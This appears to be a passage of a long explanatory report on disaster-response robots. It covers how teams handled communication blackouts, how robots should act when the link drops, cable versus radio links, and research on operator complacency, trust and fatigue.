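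A compressed photograph of 100 kilobytes would take about 83 seconds to cross the slow link, while the positions of 30 joints, at 16 bits each, would take a twentieth of a second. Many teams therefore kept the last picture and three-dimensional scan on the screen and used the slow link to update the robot's posture, so that a "ghost" of the robot moved through the old scene. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) reports that 19 of the 20 teams studied combined several kinds of sensor data in one view.

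The team from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, which came second, used this method to turn the valve. An operator placed a virtual valve over the real one in the scan, and the software planned the hand's movements relative to the virtual valve. The method depends on an accurate estimate of the robot's position. Some robots completed the whole grasping motion with the valve beside the hand instead of in it.

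Atkeson, Babu and colleagues collected teams' reports on their own runs in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* They write that no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. Operators mostly located objects by marking them in pictures or scans. The software then planned the robot's steps, which operators could correct. On the two-legged Atlas robots, which seven teams used, the software also kept the robot balanced. Operators wanted to be able to switch quickly between levels of control, from choosing a task down to moving a single joint.

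Operators on each of the top six teams made major errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues found no sign that robots fell because they moved too fast, but rushing caused problems for the operators. The researchers concluded that operators were responsible for the robots' good performance and also for many failures, and that better interfaces would be the most cost-effective improvement.

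The researchers did not count how many falls had each cause, so there is no percentage to compare with Murphy's figure of about 51% for human error in real deployments. The reports were voluntary, and the researchers had competed themselves. Many problems also had causes other than operator error. Software bugs caused falls or poor performance for three teams, despite extensive testing. Another robot fell because its estimate of the ground level was off by 4 centimetres.

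The robot's shape also affected how often it fell. In attempts at movement tasks, Boston Engineering recorded falls at a rate of 2.4% for robots that could stand without actively balancing, such as those on wheels or tracks, and 10.3% for the rest. A team lost ten minutes when its robot fell, so an operator error could lose much more time on an unstable robot than on a stable one.

*NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how team WPI-CMU's software detected likely failures and stopped the robot so that a remote supervisor could step in. When the robot nearly pushed itself over during the drilling task, the software froze it, which gave the operator time to rebalance it manually. It was the only Atlas that did not fall during the Finals, though the automatic stop was not the only reason. The team also worked slowly and used cameras on the robot's knees to check its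 footing.

DARPA did not plan all of the link failures. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in front of the stairs, where it should have had full communications under the rules. CHIMP, a tracked robot from another team, apparently lost contact while driving and crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues think the robot could easily have been programmed to stop. They also regretted that their own team, WPI-CMU, had not planned for conditions worse than expected.

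DARPA had designed the event to favour robots with more autonomy, but Boston Engineering found little link between autonomy and success. Practice and preparation seemed to matter more. Highly trained teams that simulated movements before making them were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without these advantages.

This finding applies to conditions in which the slow connection was meant to stay on and the valve was still in the same place after every blackout. Boston Engineering warns that ghost displays would work less well in changing surroundings, and that a complete blackout would require much more autonomy. In a burning warehouse, a scan from 30 seconds ago might show a clear aisle where a rack has since fallen.

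### Robots out of contact underground

In DARPA's next contest for disaster robots, the Subterranean Challenge, robots routinely lost contact with their human supervisor. Each team had several robots underground, and only one supervisor could command them. Between contacts, the robots had to work largely by themselves, according to All About Circuits' *DARPA's Subterranean Challenge Tasks Engineers with Communication and Sensor Issues*.

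The supervisor's job was closer to approving plans than to driving. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* describes a run in which a tracked robot requested confirmation before using a staircase, then went down by itself and explored about 150 metres of the lower level. But a supervisor can't protect a robot from a danger they don't know about. An operator in the missions by Robinson and colleagues said robots may have entered dangerous places without the operators noticing, and wanted the robots to report such places.

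The 2021 final had 40 objects to find. The two leading teams scored 23 points each, and the two weakest found two objects each. Robots could therefore do useful work out of contact, but even the best teams missed many objects. A rescue service using such robots in a mine could not assume an area was empty just because the robots had reported nobody there.

Software has since taken over more of the work that operators did in 2015. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes how IHMC's robot needed close teleoperation throughout the Finals, and lost time when operators had to wait for a blackout to end before they could mark an object. IHMC's current humanoid, Alex, goes through doors and sorts objects automatically in tens of seconds, with little attention from its operator. A 30-second blackout would matter much less if the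 robot can finish going through a door by itself. However, the laboratory is describing its own robot, and a familiar door is much easier to get through than one warped by fire.

### What the robot should do when the link drops

Lost-link behaviour is what the robot is programmed to do when it loses contact with its operator. No single behaviour is right for every disaster, as the table shows.

| Lost-link behaviour | When it works | When it is wrong |
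|---|---|---|
| Stop and wait | The robot is on a clear, level floor | In a warehouse fire, the robot stops beside a burning rack and the heat destroys it |
| Retrace the path | The route behind the robot is unchanged | After an earthquake, an aftershock has dropped rubble on the route |
| Return home directly | A drone is over open ground | At a wildfire, the drone climbs to its preset height and into the path of a helicopter |
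| Continue to a safe place | The place was checked recently | During a gas leak, the wind has changed and the place is now full of explosive gas |
| Finish the current step | The robot is closing a valve to stop a leak | In a collapsed building, the robot is lifting a beam that has started to slip towards a trapped person |

A robot that stops where there is no signal may also never regain contact. It might be better for the warehouse robot to stop, wait 30 seconds, then back up to the last place with a good signal and wait there. If the temperature rises, it could leave the building at once. The incident commander and the operator should agree on this behaviour before the mission and change it as the fire spreads, while they still have a link.

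The software also needs a rule for deciding when the link is lost. If it waits 2 seconds before braking, the tracked robot travels about 1.1 metres after the last command. If it waits only 0.2 seconds, the robot travels about 0.2 metres but halts at every brief interruption. A longer wait is reasonable on an open floor but dangerous near an edge.

When the link returns, the robot should discard any old commands that arrive late and report what it did during the gap. The operator should then accept control again, because the robot may have moved since the last picture.

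### Quince and the choice of link

Quince, a tracked robot built by the Chiba Institute of Technology and Tohoku University, explored the damaged reactor buildings at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. It used a communication cable because radio was unreliable behind the plant's thick walls. On 20 October, it climbed to the upper floors of the Unit 2 building to take measurements. The cable failed on the way back, and the operators lost contact. Quince remained on the third floor, where the radiation was too dangerous for people to retrieve it.

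Quince was lost because its cable broke, a fault that would have been simple to repair in a workshop. To get out, the robot would have had to navigate down the stairs by itself with the damaged cable attached. A robot that depends on a cable therefore needs a plan for when the cable fails, such as a backup radio or a second robot that can bring a radio closer.

Cables still have strong advantages. They work through any amount of concrete, nobody else's traffic can crowd them, and some can supply power or pull the robot out. Their main weakness is that they snag and drag. Friction multiplies the force needed to pull a cable around corners:

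force at the robot = force at the far end × e^(friction coefficient × total angle in radians)

With a friction coefficient of 0.3, four right-angled corners multiply the force needed to pull a cable by about 6.6. A reel on the robot avoids most of this friction on the way in, because the cable lies still behind it. On the way out, the robot has to wind the cable in or avoid driving over it. Several cabled robots in one building could also tangle each other's cables.

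Radio relays let a signal go around corners without a cable. Robots can drop them along the route, or a robot can park and act as a relay itself. *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments* describes the use of both methods. One robot turned too close to an obstacle and snapped off all its relays, because the engineers had left them out of the software's model of the robot's shape. The robot happened to be within range, but farther in, the same accident could have left it unable to extend the network.

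In a mesh network, each radio can pass on data for the others, so messages may find another route if one radio fails. Edlinger and colleagues plan to use one for longer distances and thick-walled buildings. But each extra relay can reduce bandwidth. A relay that receives and forwards data on the same channel can't do both at once, so a route with one relay carries at most half as much data as a direct link. The team's robot needed 8.5 megabits per second, so with one such relay it would need a channel that carries at least 17. Homeland Security's announcement of its El Paso trial, in Newsroom America, includes no figures for how well the mesh radios worked.

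For a single robot going deep into a concrete building, a cable with a radio as backup is probably the best choice. A mesh network suits a group of robots spread over a large site, as long as the radios have their own batteries. Neither can guarantee a connection, so each robot still needs a safe default behaviour for when the link is lost.

### Where remote control may be relied on

Engineers usually measure the mobile network to decide where a remotely driven road vehicle may operate. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue that these measurements are the wrong basis for safety, because the manufacturer controls neither the phone masts nor the number of people using them. They propose allowing teleoperation only where the vehicle can reach a safe state without a connection.

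An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Companies often present teleoperation as a way to extend this domain. For example, a remote operator can guide a self-driving car through roadworks that its software can't handle. But if the link fails partway through, the car has to rely on that same software.

Brettin and colleagues propose a separate system used only to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. It must interpret its surroundings well enough to stop without causing an accident, but it needn't be able to complete the journey. Braking in a straight line is not enough, because some of the same researchers found in an earlier simulation that it could make a following car hit the vehicle from behind.

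In one example, the self-driving software can handle a motorway only in dry weather, while the separate system can also stop the car safely in rain. A remote operator may therefore take over when it rains. Neither system can handle snow, so nobody may drive the car remotely in snow, however good the connection is.

The proposal relies on an ability that engineers can test instead of a perfect connection, which nobody can guarantee. It also drops the assumption that a remote operator can help wherever the software fails. Building the separate system would be difficult because it must handle the conditions that the main software was not designed for. The proposal is a design argument, and the researchers have not tested such a system on the road.

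Slow ground robots can meet this standard more easily than cars where stopping is safe. Stopping beside a burning rack is not safe, so the operator should rely on remote control there only if the robot can back away by itself. On a staircase that people are using to escape, the robot must be able to get off the stairs by itself, or a crew member with a rope must stay within reach.

Applied strictly, the rule would sometimes keep robots out of the places where rescuers need them most. Brettin and colleagues mention natural disasters and people in immediate danger as possible exceptions that need more study. An exception is easiest to justify when losing the link would endanger only the robot. An incident commander might accept a high chance of losing a robot in an empty building to find out whether a tank is about to explode, but should be much more careful if the robot could trap someone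 behind it.

### Finishing a task without the operator

Some tasks are safer to finish than to abandon halfway. In *Prompt2Auto*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that continues a movement after losing contact with its remote operator. The operator used the arm to draw a complete treble clef on a whiteboard, then started a second one beside it at a different size and angle. Partway through the second drawing, the researchers cut the connection. The software detected the loss, and the arm finished the drawing by itself.

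The software learns from a single demonstration. It records how the movement changes from one moment to the next, relative to its starting point, so it can recognise the same shape in another position. When the operator's commands stop, it compares the unfinished movement with the demonstration, works out the new scale and predicts the next small step. It uses each predicted step to predict the next one, so small errors can build up over a long movement.

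The method, called Gaussian process regression, also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. But the published stopping rule stops the arm only when the uncertainty is high and the predicted position is near the end of the demonstrated movement. If the software became very uncertain in the middle of the drawing, this rule alone would not stop the arm. Yang and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty to control whether the robot may act, which would be essential near people or dangerous equipment.

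The drawing shows that the idea can work, but the researchers report no success rate for repeated disconnections. The arm moved across a flat, unobstructed board, and they expect difficulty with tasks involving a lot of contact or sudden impacts. A disaster robot could perhaps use the method to finish withdrawing its arm from a narrow opening, if nothing had moved since the operator last saw the scene. To turn a stiff valve, the robot would also have to measure the force and stop if the valve jammed.

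## How far operators rely on automation and miss its errors

Even with a perfect radio link, an operator can correct only the errors they notice. People tend to notice fewer as they get used to a machine that usually works and check it too little, which is called automation complacency. The out-of-the-loop problem is that an operator who has only been watching responds more slowly and less well when they have to act than one who was in control all along. Operators can also trust a robot too little, by taking over when it was doing well or by never sending it in.

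### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why people make awkward backups for machines. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate and removes the easy work that used to provide practice.

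An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with very few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so after months of monitoring, a former expert may control the plant like a beginner and be unable to tell a fault in the plant from their own clumsiness. Similarly, if the warehouse robot drifted to the right under manual control, its operator might not know whether the cause was a loose track or their own steering. Bainbridge argued that a person taking over needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, because something has usually gone wrong by then.

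Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack their skills. Disaster robotics is at an earlier stage of automation, and people still drive most ground robots throughout a mission. A fire service that bought a self-driving robot tomorrow would therefore have drivers with the experience to supervise it, but it might not have them in ten years.

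Practice alone doesn't tell an operator what is happening now. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. They used that time to build up predictions and decisions about what the plant would do next, which are more useful than a list of readings. A remote operator who must act within seconds of a robot's call has very little of this knowledge.

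Monitoring is difficult too. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display where very little happens. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The job is also contradictory, because a company installs a computer to make certain decisions better than a person can, then asks a person to check those decisions. At best, the person can judge whether the results look acceptable.

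The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to disaster robots, since video from a moving robot is more eventful than a row of steady dials, but rare failures are still a problem. Carlson and colleagues measured an average of 24 hours between failures in their 2004 records. If failures came at a steady rate, an operator who supervised ten two-hour searches would have about a 43% chance of never seeing one. With a robot ten times as reliable, the chance would be 92%. The operator would have good reason to trust the robot but almost no experience of its failures. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in operator training.

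### Missing the failures of steady automation

*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's research. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured complacency directly in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants kept the aircraft on target and managed its fuel by hand, while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to catch.

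For some participants, an automated routine detected the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the steady routine were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions it had missed. But when watching for malfunctions was their only task, people detected the missed ones very efficiently with either kind of routine.

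Participants in this experiment therefore became complacent only when they had something else to do. This is a sensible way to divide attention, because checking a routine that seems predictable takes time away from flying the plane. A robot operator who is also answering the incident commander's questions is in a similar position.

The result for people with a single task offers limited reassurance. The sessions lasted only half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge thought anyone could watch an uneventful display, and malfunctions were much more frequent than they would be with a reliable robot. Constant watching also worked poorly in the ThriftyDAgger test, even though people had no other task.

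Complacency also makes a common safety calculation too optimistic. In this calculation, a manufacturer tests the software and the operator separately and multiplies their error rates. Suppose a robot's software misses 10% of the casualties its camera passes, and a person watching the same video alone would miss 20%. If their errors were unrelated, together they would miss 2%, as the manufacturer expects. But if the person gets used to waiting for the software to draw a box around each casualty, and notices only a quarter of those without a box, together they would miss 7.5%.

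### Taking over after watching

To study the out-of-the-loop problem, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using rules based on human expertise. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. The amount of control people kept while the system was working strongly affected how much awareness they lost.

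Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who watch a computer choose a route can follow along without comparing the options or predicting what will happen, as they would have to if they chose it themselves. In the handover at the loading dock, this would lengthen the orientation step, which already took 7 of the 13 seconds.

Later experiments compared different amounts of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and finding faults in industrial processes. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, which three of these researchers published in 2014. DOA stands for degree of automation, which rises when the computer does more of a task or has more authority over it. The "lumberjack effect", named after the idea that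 taller trees fall harder, is the hypothesis that more automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it when the automation fails.

The table shows the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and each measure. A value of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
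| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the lumberjack effect, but they show only how consistently a measure changed, not by how much. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. A fire service couldn't use the results to work out how many extra seconds a takeover would need.

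Situation awareness also varied between the individual experiments, falling with more automation in five, not changing in four and rising in two. One of those two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which compared several ways of sharing a control task between person and computer. There, more automation hardly affected performance after a breakdown, and people reported a higher workload.

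The pattern was stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only gathers and interprets information with automation that also chooses or carries out an action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with performance after a breakdown reached −0.90. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same research group ran both, so the −0.90 correlation is a weak basis for a design rule and should be tested in more experiments.

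If the rule did hold for search robots, the important distinction would be between software that marks warm spots on a map and software that decides which aisle to search next. An operator who still chooses the aisle has to keep track of where the robot has been and what is left to search.

### How automation hides its own failures

Automation can also hide errors by changing the feedback an operator gets. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, so nothing looks wrong until the controller reaches its limit. Suppose the warehouse robot's left track begins to slip and the software slows the right track to match. The robot keeps driving straight, and the operator sees nothing wrong until the left track comes off. Under manual control, the operator might have noticed the robot pulling to one side several minutes earlier.

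Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously because gradual decline is hard for the person monitoring them to notice. Engineers often prefer performance to degrade gradually. As a compromise, the robot's software could keep compensating for a fault and show the operator how much it is compensating. A message that the left track needs 30% more power than the right, for example, would give the operator time to turn back.

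The causes need different solutions. An attention check might help an operator who is looking at another screen, but it can't reveal a slipping track that the software has hidden. Showing the power difference won't restore lost driving skills. A service whose operators have missed errors should find out why before it buys a solution.

### The dispute over trained crews

Most participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students, and only three of the 18 experiments used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) therefore tested licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of an entire power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support.

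Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness increased with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They also did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after a failure. They advised designers to be cautious in applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. In an earlier exchange, they had gone further, arguing that simple and complex systems differ in kind and that experiments on one may not predict results in the other.

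Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear experiment was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the computer support breaks down or gives bad advice. In the experiment, a valve in the plant did not close, but the computer support kept working. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve.

They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew how important each reading was. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference, and the experiment did not measure routine performance. When the researchers asked them directly, operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

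Both groups were defending their own earlier work, but the objection about the valve is convincing and matters for disaster robots. If a rack collapses in front of the robot, the software still works, as it did when the valve stuck, so more automation could leave the operator freer to deal with the problem. But if the software mistakes the fallen rack for open floor, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment provides little evidence of how well an operator would respond.

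Jamieson and Skraaning still have a point that trained crews with good procedures may keep track of an automated system much better than students who have just learned a task. Wickens and colleagues agree that the effect in real workplaces is an open question. There has also been less research on remotely operated machines than on aircraft. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations*, which tested people controlling a simulated robot arm, noted that earlier studies had concentrated on fields such as aviation and medicine.

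Experienced users stepped in later than novices in the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues. This could mean that experience makes people complacent or that it teaches them when a robot can free itself. The robot ran into trouble in every tunnel, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Following a robot that has already made mistakes

The best-known experiment on excessive trust in emergency robots tested evacuees. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot guide 26 volunteers, one at a time, to a meeting room. The robot guided half of them badly. Once each volunteer was in the room, the researchers released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot then directed the volunteer towards an unfamiliar exit, although the volunteer could have left through the door they had used to enter. All 26 followed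 the robot.

The researchers then tested more extreme robot failures with a few more volunteers. Even when the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most of them did not leave the way they had come in.

These results don't show how a robot operator would behave. The volunteers were inside the building, with an alarm sounding and little time to think. They had no training, no map and no responsibility for the robot. Some may also have assumed that a university would not lead them into danger. An operator sits outside, can compare the robot's choice with other information and knows that judging the robot is part of the job. But the operator also faces no personal danger and may supervise the robot for hours, which makes complacency more likely.

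People do not always overlook a robot's mistakes, even when evacuating. In virtual-maze experiments published in 2017, Robinette and colleagues let people decide in each of two rounds whether to use a robot guide. After the robot performed poorly, people trusted it much less, and those who trusted it less were also less likely to use it again. Urgency or the robot's physical presence may explain why people behaved differently in a smoky corridor with a robot pointing the way. The choice was also more explicit in the maze, because the experiment asked people whether they wanted the robot's help.

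The evacuation experiment suggests that incident commanders who send a robot to lead people out of a building cannot count on evacuees to notice when its route is bad. The operator has to check the route before the robot reaches anyone, since people may follow it into a dead end.

### Trusting a working robot too little

Operators can also reject automation that would have helped them. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be there at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Bainbridge attributed this partly to skill and status. Monitoring was boring but carried a lot of responsibility, and it gave operators no chance to maintain the skills they would need in an emergency. Operators may therefore take over needlessly in some cases to get practice they aren't otherwise given.

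Distrust can also make operators do the work twice. Bainbridge describes a study from 1980 in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without it. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their workload. A robot operator who redraws every route the software proposes would take on similar extra work. False alarms are a common cause of this distrust.

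How much damage needless corrections do depends on how good the robot is. Suppose that it chooses the right way at 95 of 100 junctions. If the operator corrects three of the five wrong choices but also overrules four of the 95 right ones, the team ends up with six wrong turns, one more than the robot would have made alone. If the operator overrules only two of the right ones, the team makes four wrong turns. The operator's corrections help only when

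share of errors × chance of catching an error × harm from an error > share of correct choices × chance of overruling one × harm from a needless correction

It is harder for an operator to improve on a robot's choices when the robot is more accurate. If a robot is right at 95 of 100 junctions, and missing a wrong choice does as much harm as overruling a right one, the operator must be at least 19 times as likely to correct a wrong choice as to overrule a right one, or the interventions will do more harm than good. If the robot is right at 99 of 100 junctions, the operator must be at least 99 times as likely.

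In a rescue, a missed casualty and an unnecessary check rarely do equal harm. If driving past a casualty is 100 times as bad as a wasted look behind a rack, an operator who often checks and finds nothing is doing the job well. Operators improved on good software in Robinson and colleagues' missions, but not in routine conditions.

Needless manual driving can also make a search less successful, as it did for the beginners in the Idaho laboratory's experiments. Even so, disaster crews seem to prefer manual control. Germany's nuclear emergency service, for example, owns a varied fleet of robots with no autonomous functions.

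*Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* describes how hard the operator's job can be. In the second mission of its field exercise, trainees had to open a door by its handle with a wire loop on the robot's arm, drive up a steep ramp, find an object the size of a small battery and put it in a shielded container. The mission took about 65 minutes on average. Two of the three trainees needed a team member near the robot to talk them through getting it out safely, which might not be possible after a real radiation leak.

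The trainees were robotics researchers, and the service's own operators would probably have done better. The exercise had no autonomous robot for comparison, so it can't show whether software would have helped. The researchers suggest introducing automation gradually, with functions that the operator can switch on and off. A crew could then find out whether software climbs the ramp better than an operator does, without also trusting it to pick up the radioactive object.

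A commander can reasonably refuse to deploy an untested autonomous function. Manzini and colleagues were right to hold back the software that reported undamaged roads as damaged. Crews trust a robot too little when they have good evidence that it works and still don't use it. This mistake is hard to measure because an unused robot can't break down and so doesn't appear in failure counts. Incident reports are also much more likely to mention a robot that got stuck than an unused one that could have found a casualty ten minutes sooner.

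Operators in the missions by Robinson and colleagues trusted the robots more and rated them as more competent after watching them search without human help. But the operators still couldn't always follow what the robots were doing, so their trust had grown faster than their understanding. This could lead to complacency if the robots later work somewhere they handle less well.

### Attention checks

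An attention check requires the operator to show they are watching, for example by pressing a button every few minutes. Bainbridge was sceptical of an older version, in which plant operators had to write down readings at regular intervals, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported a similar problem with much better technology, a highly reliable automated car that people supervised on a test track. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automated car did not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

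The drivers apparently expected the car to deal with it. Attention checks have been shown to keep people looking, but that alone is not enough. For a robot operator, a question about the scene, such as which aisle the robot is in or what is blocking the next one, would be a better check than a button. It would test part of the operator's situation awareness, although frequent questions would distract from the search.

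### Explanations

A robot might explain its decision by outlining the patch of floor it classified as too soft, or by listing the two routes it rejected. Bainbridge argued that if a person has to monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must make them with methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An operator who disagrees can then trace the reasoning back to the step where it went wrong.

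Explanations can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in 2021 with people who used AI advice to judge reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test. People did better with the advice, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

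Unlike someone reading a review, an operator looking through a robot's camera can sometimes check an explanation at a glance, as with the plastic sheet that the warehouse robot registered as a wall. An explanation that the operator can compare with the scene is probably useful, while one that only makes the software sound careful may do harm. In Johnson's meta-analysis, described below, results were better when systems made clear why control had changed, but the analysis does not isolate the effect of explanations.

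### Displayed confidence

Software can also show its confidence in each decision. This helped pilots in an experiment that John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 simulated approaches with a decision aid that advised them on dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw updated estimates of its confidence as the situation changed.

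The pilots who saw the aid's current confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more closely. This is good evidence because the study tested trained people on a realistic task and measured an outcome that matters.

Showing operators the software's confidence works only if that confidence is lower when the software is more likely to be wrong. It may be badly off in thick smoke or rubble, because the developers probably had little data from such conditions. If the display showed 95% confidence that a shadow was a hole, it would encourage the operator to accept the error. Before relying on the display, a fire service should test it in conditions like those at a real fire and check whether about 90% of the decisions marked as 90% certain were correct.

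### Planted failures

Making a robot less reliable on purpose is a poor way to keep its operator alert, although variable reliability had that effect in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment. Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting such a system, and it would be absurd to weaken a search robot during a real search.

Making automation fail on purpose during training is safer, and it can reduce complacency. In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues in Berlin had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told that it could fail, but they still did not check everything they should have.

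A fire service could test operators by planting errors in recorded missions. A trainer would change some of the robot's routes and detections, for example by deleting the box around a casualty, and the operator would then review them all. The service should count both the errors the operator catches and the robot's correct decisions that the operator overrules, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

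Such a test needs many errors to be informative. If an operator catches all 20 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%. The operator knows that the trainer has probably planted something, so they will catch a larger share of errors than on a real night when the robot has worked perfectly for three hours. Mixing the changed recordings with many unchanged ones would make the test more realistic, but also much longer.

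### Periodic manual control

Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impossible. Such practice is meant to preserve skills, but it can also help people notice errors. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a period of manual control in a flight simulation similar to the one from 1993. An automated routine monitored the engine instruments for three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, some participants took over this task for ten minutes before the routine resumed.

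All the groups detected few of the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. The people who then worked manually for ten minutes went on to detect significantly more failures than those whose routine stayed on throughout. Disaster teams likewise need to catch errors that automation misses.

*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes a less encouraging experiment, in which 30 people performed a simulated control task while monitoring a gauge. The researchers varied how much of the time the task was automated, from none to all. This had little effect on situation awareness or performance at the main task, compared with the level of automation. It mainly changed people's workload and how well they monitored the gauge.

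The two results are compatible because detecting an automation failure differs from performing well at a task overall. Together, they suggest that short periods of manual control can refresh an operator's attention but won't make up for a poor division of work between the person and the software.

The timing of manual periods may also matter. Johnson's *Teaming with Technology* combined studies from 2000 to 2025 of systems that shift work between people and software as conditions change. These systems reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust developed in a healthier way when events or signs of the operator's state triggered a shift and the system made the reason clear. The studies concerned industrial work, so the size of the gains may differ for disaster robots.

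The operator of the warehouse robot could drive it along one clear aisle after every few that the software searches. This would show them how the tracks respond that day and how far the camera can see through the smoke. But manual driving is slower, and the operator may make errors that the software would not. A crew should therefore do this only where a mistake would cause little harm, and never on a staircase just because a timer has run out.

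### Leaving decisions with the operator

The remedies above try to make operators who only monitor the robot more attentive. Endsley and Kiris's results suggest giving them decisions to make. The software could propose three aisles, let the operator choose one, and then drive the robot there. The operator would have to look at the map every few minutes to choose, so they would already know roughly where the robot was if it requested help.

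Having the operator choose from options listed by the software adds some time to every routine decision, and the operator may choose a worse aisle than the software would have. It also fails if the software always lists its highest-ranked option first and the operator always accepts it. An operator who has accepted the first option 50 times in a row, in under a second each time, is no longer making the decisions. A service could check for this by recording how long operators take to answer and how often they choose the first option.

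## Crews, fatigue and practice

Most experiments on missed errors test rested people in quiet rooms. An operator at a disaster may have slept three hours on a camp bed and be wearing a gas mask. In 2019, Murphy proposed a simple model of how such conditions lead to errors.

### How an emergency uses up attention

The model compares the attention a job demands with the attention a person has to give. Errors become likely when

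task demands + perceptual demands + teamwork demands > normal capacity − capacity lost to fatigue and stress

Task demands come from what the robot has to do, and they rise with a new sensor, an unfamiliar mission or a flight at night. Perceptual demands come from understanding a distant place through a camera, often from an odd angle and on a poor display. Teamwork demands come from working with other people, such as the experts and decision-makers who looked over the operators' shoulders at Hurricane Harvey in 2017.

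A new robot can raise these demands on an ordinary day too, but the crew can then rest beforehand and take breaks. In an emergency, capacity also always shrinks, because responders lose sleep and worry about the victims and the robot. Suppose a search takes 80% of an operator's normal capacity. If fatigue and stress reduce that capacity to 75%, the operator can no longer do a search they could do in training, even with the same robot in the same building.

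These percentages are illustrative, because Murphy's model has no units. A commander can't use it to predict when an operator will become unsafe, and it could explain almost any error afterwards. It is more useful before a mission, when the crew can use it to ask what has changed about the robot, the mission, the robot's environment, the people involved and their workspace.

### Kilauea and Hurricane Michael

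A CRASAR team made 28 drone flights by day and 16 by night during the Kilauea eruption in Hawaii in May 2018. In *Use of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems for Tactical Response during Kilauea Volcano*, Adams, Hart and colleagues call this the first known use of small drones in the emergency response to an eruption. Crews stood about 160 to 400 metres from the volcano in deafening noise, often wearing respirators against sulphur dioxide.

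On the first night, a pilot flew a drone model they had not used for more than a month, with a new thermal camera. They flew it from a small clearing near power lines that were hard to see. Electromagnetic interference then made the drone change direction at random, but the pilot completed the mission. Two nights later, a routine mapping flight twice failed to record its pictures correctly, and the crew got it right only by checking every step in more and more detail. The next day, a pilot lost time because the altitude limit from an earlier flight was still set.

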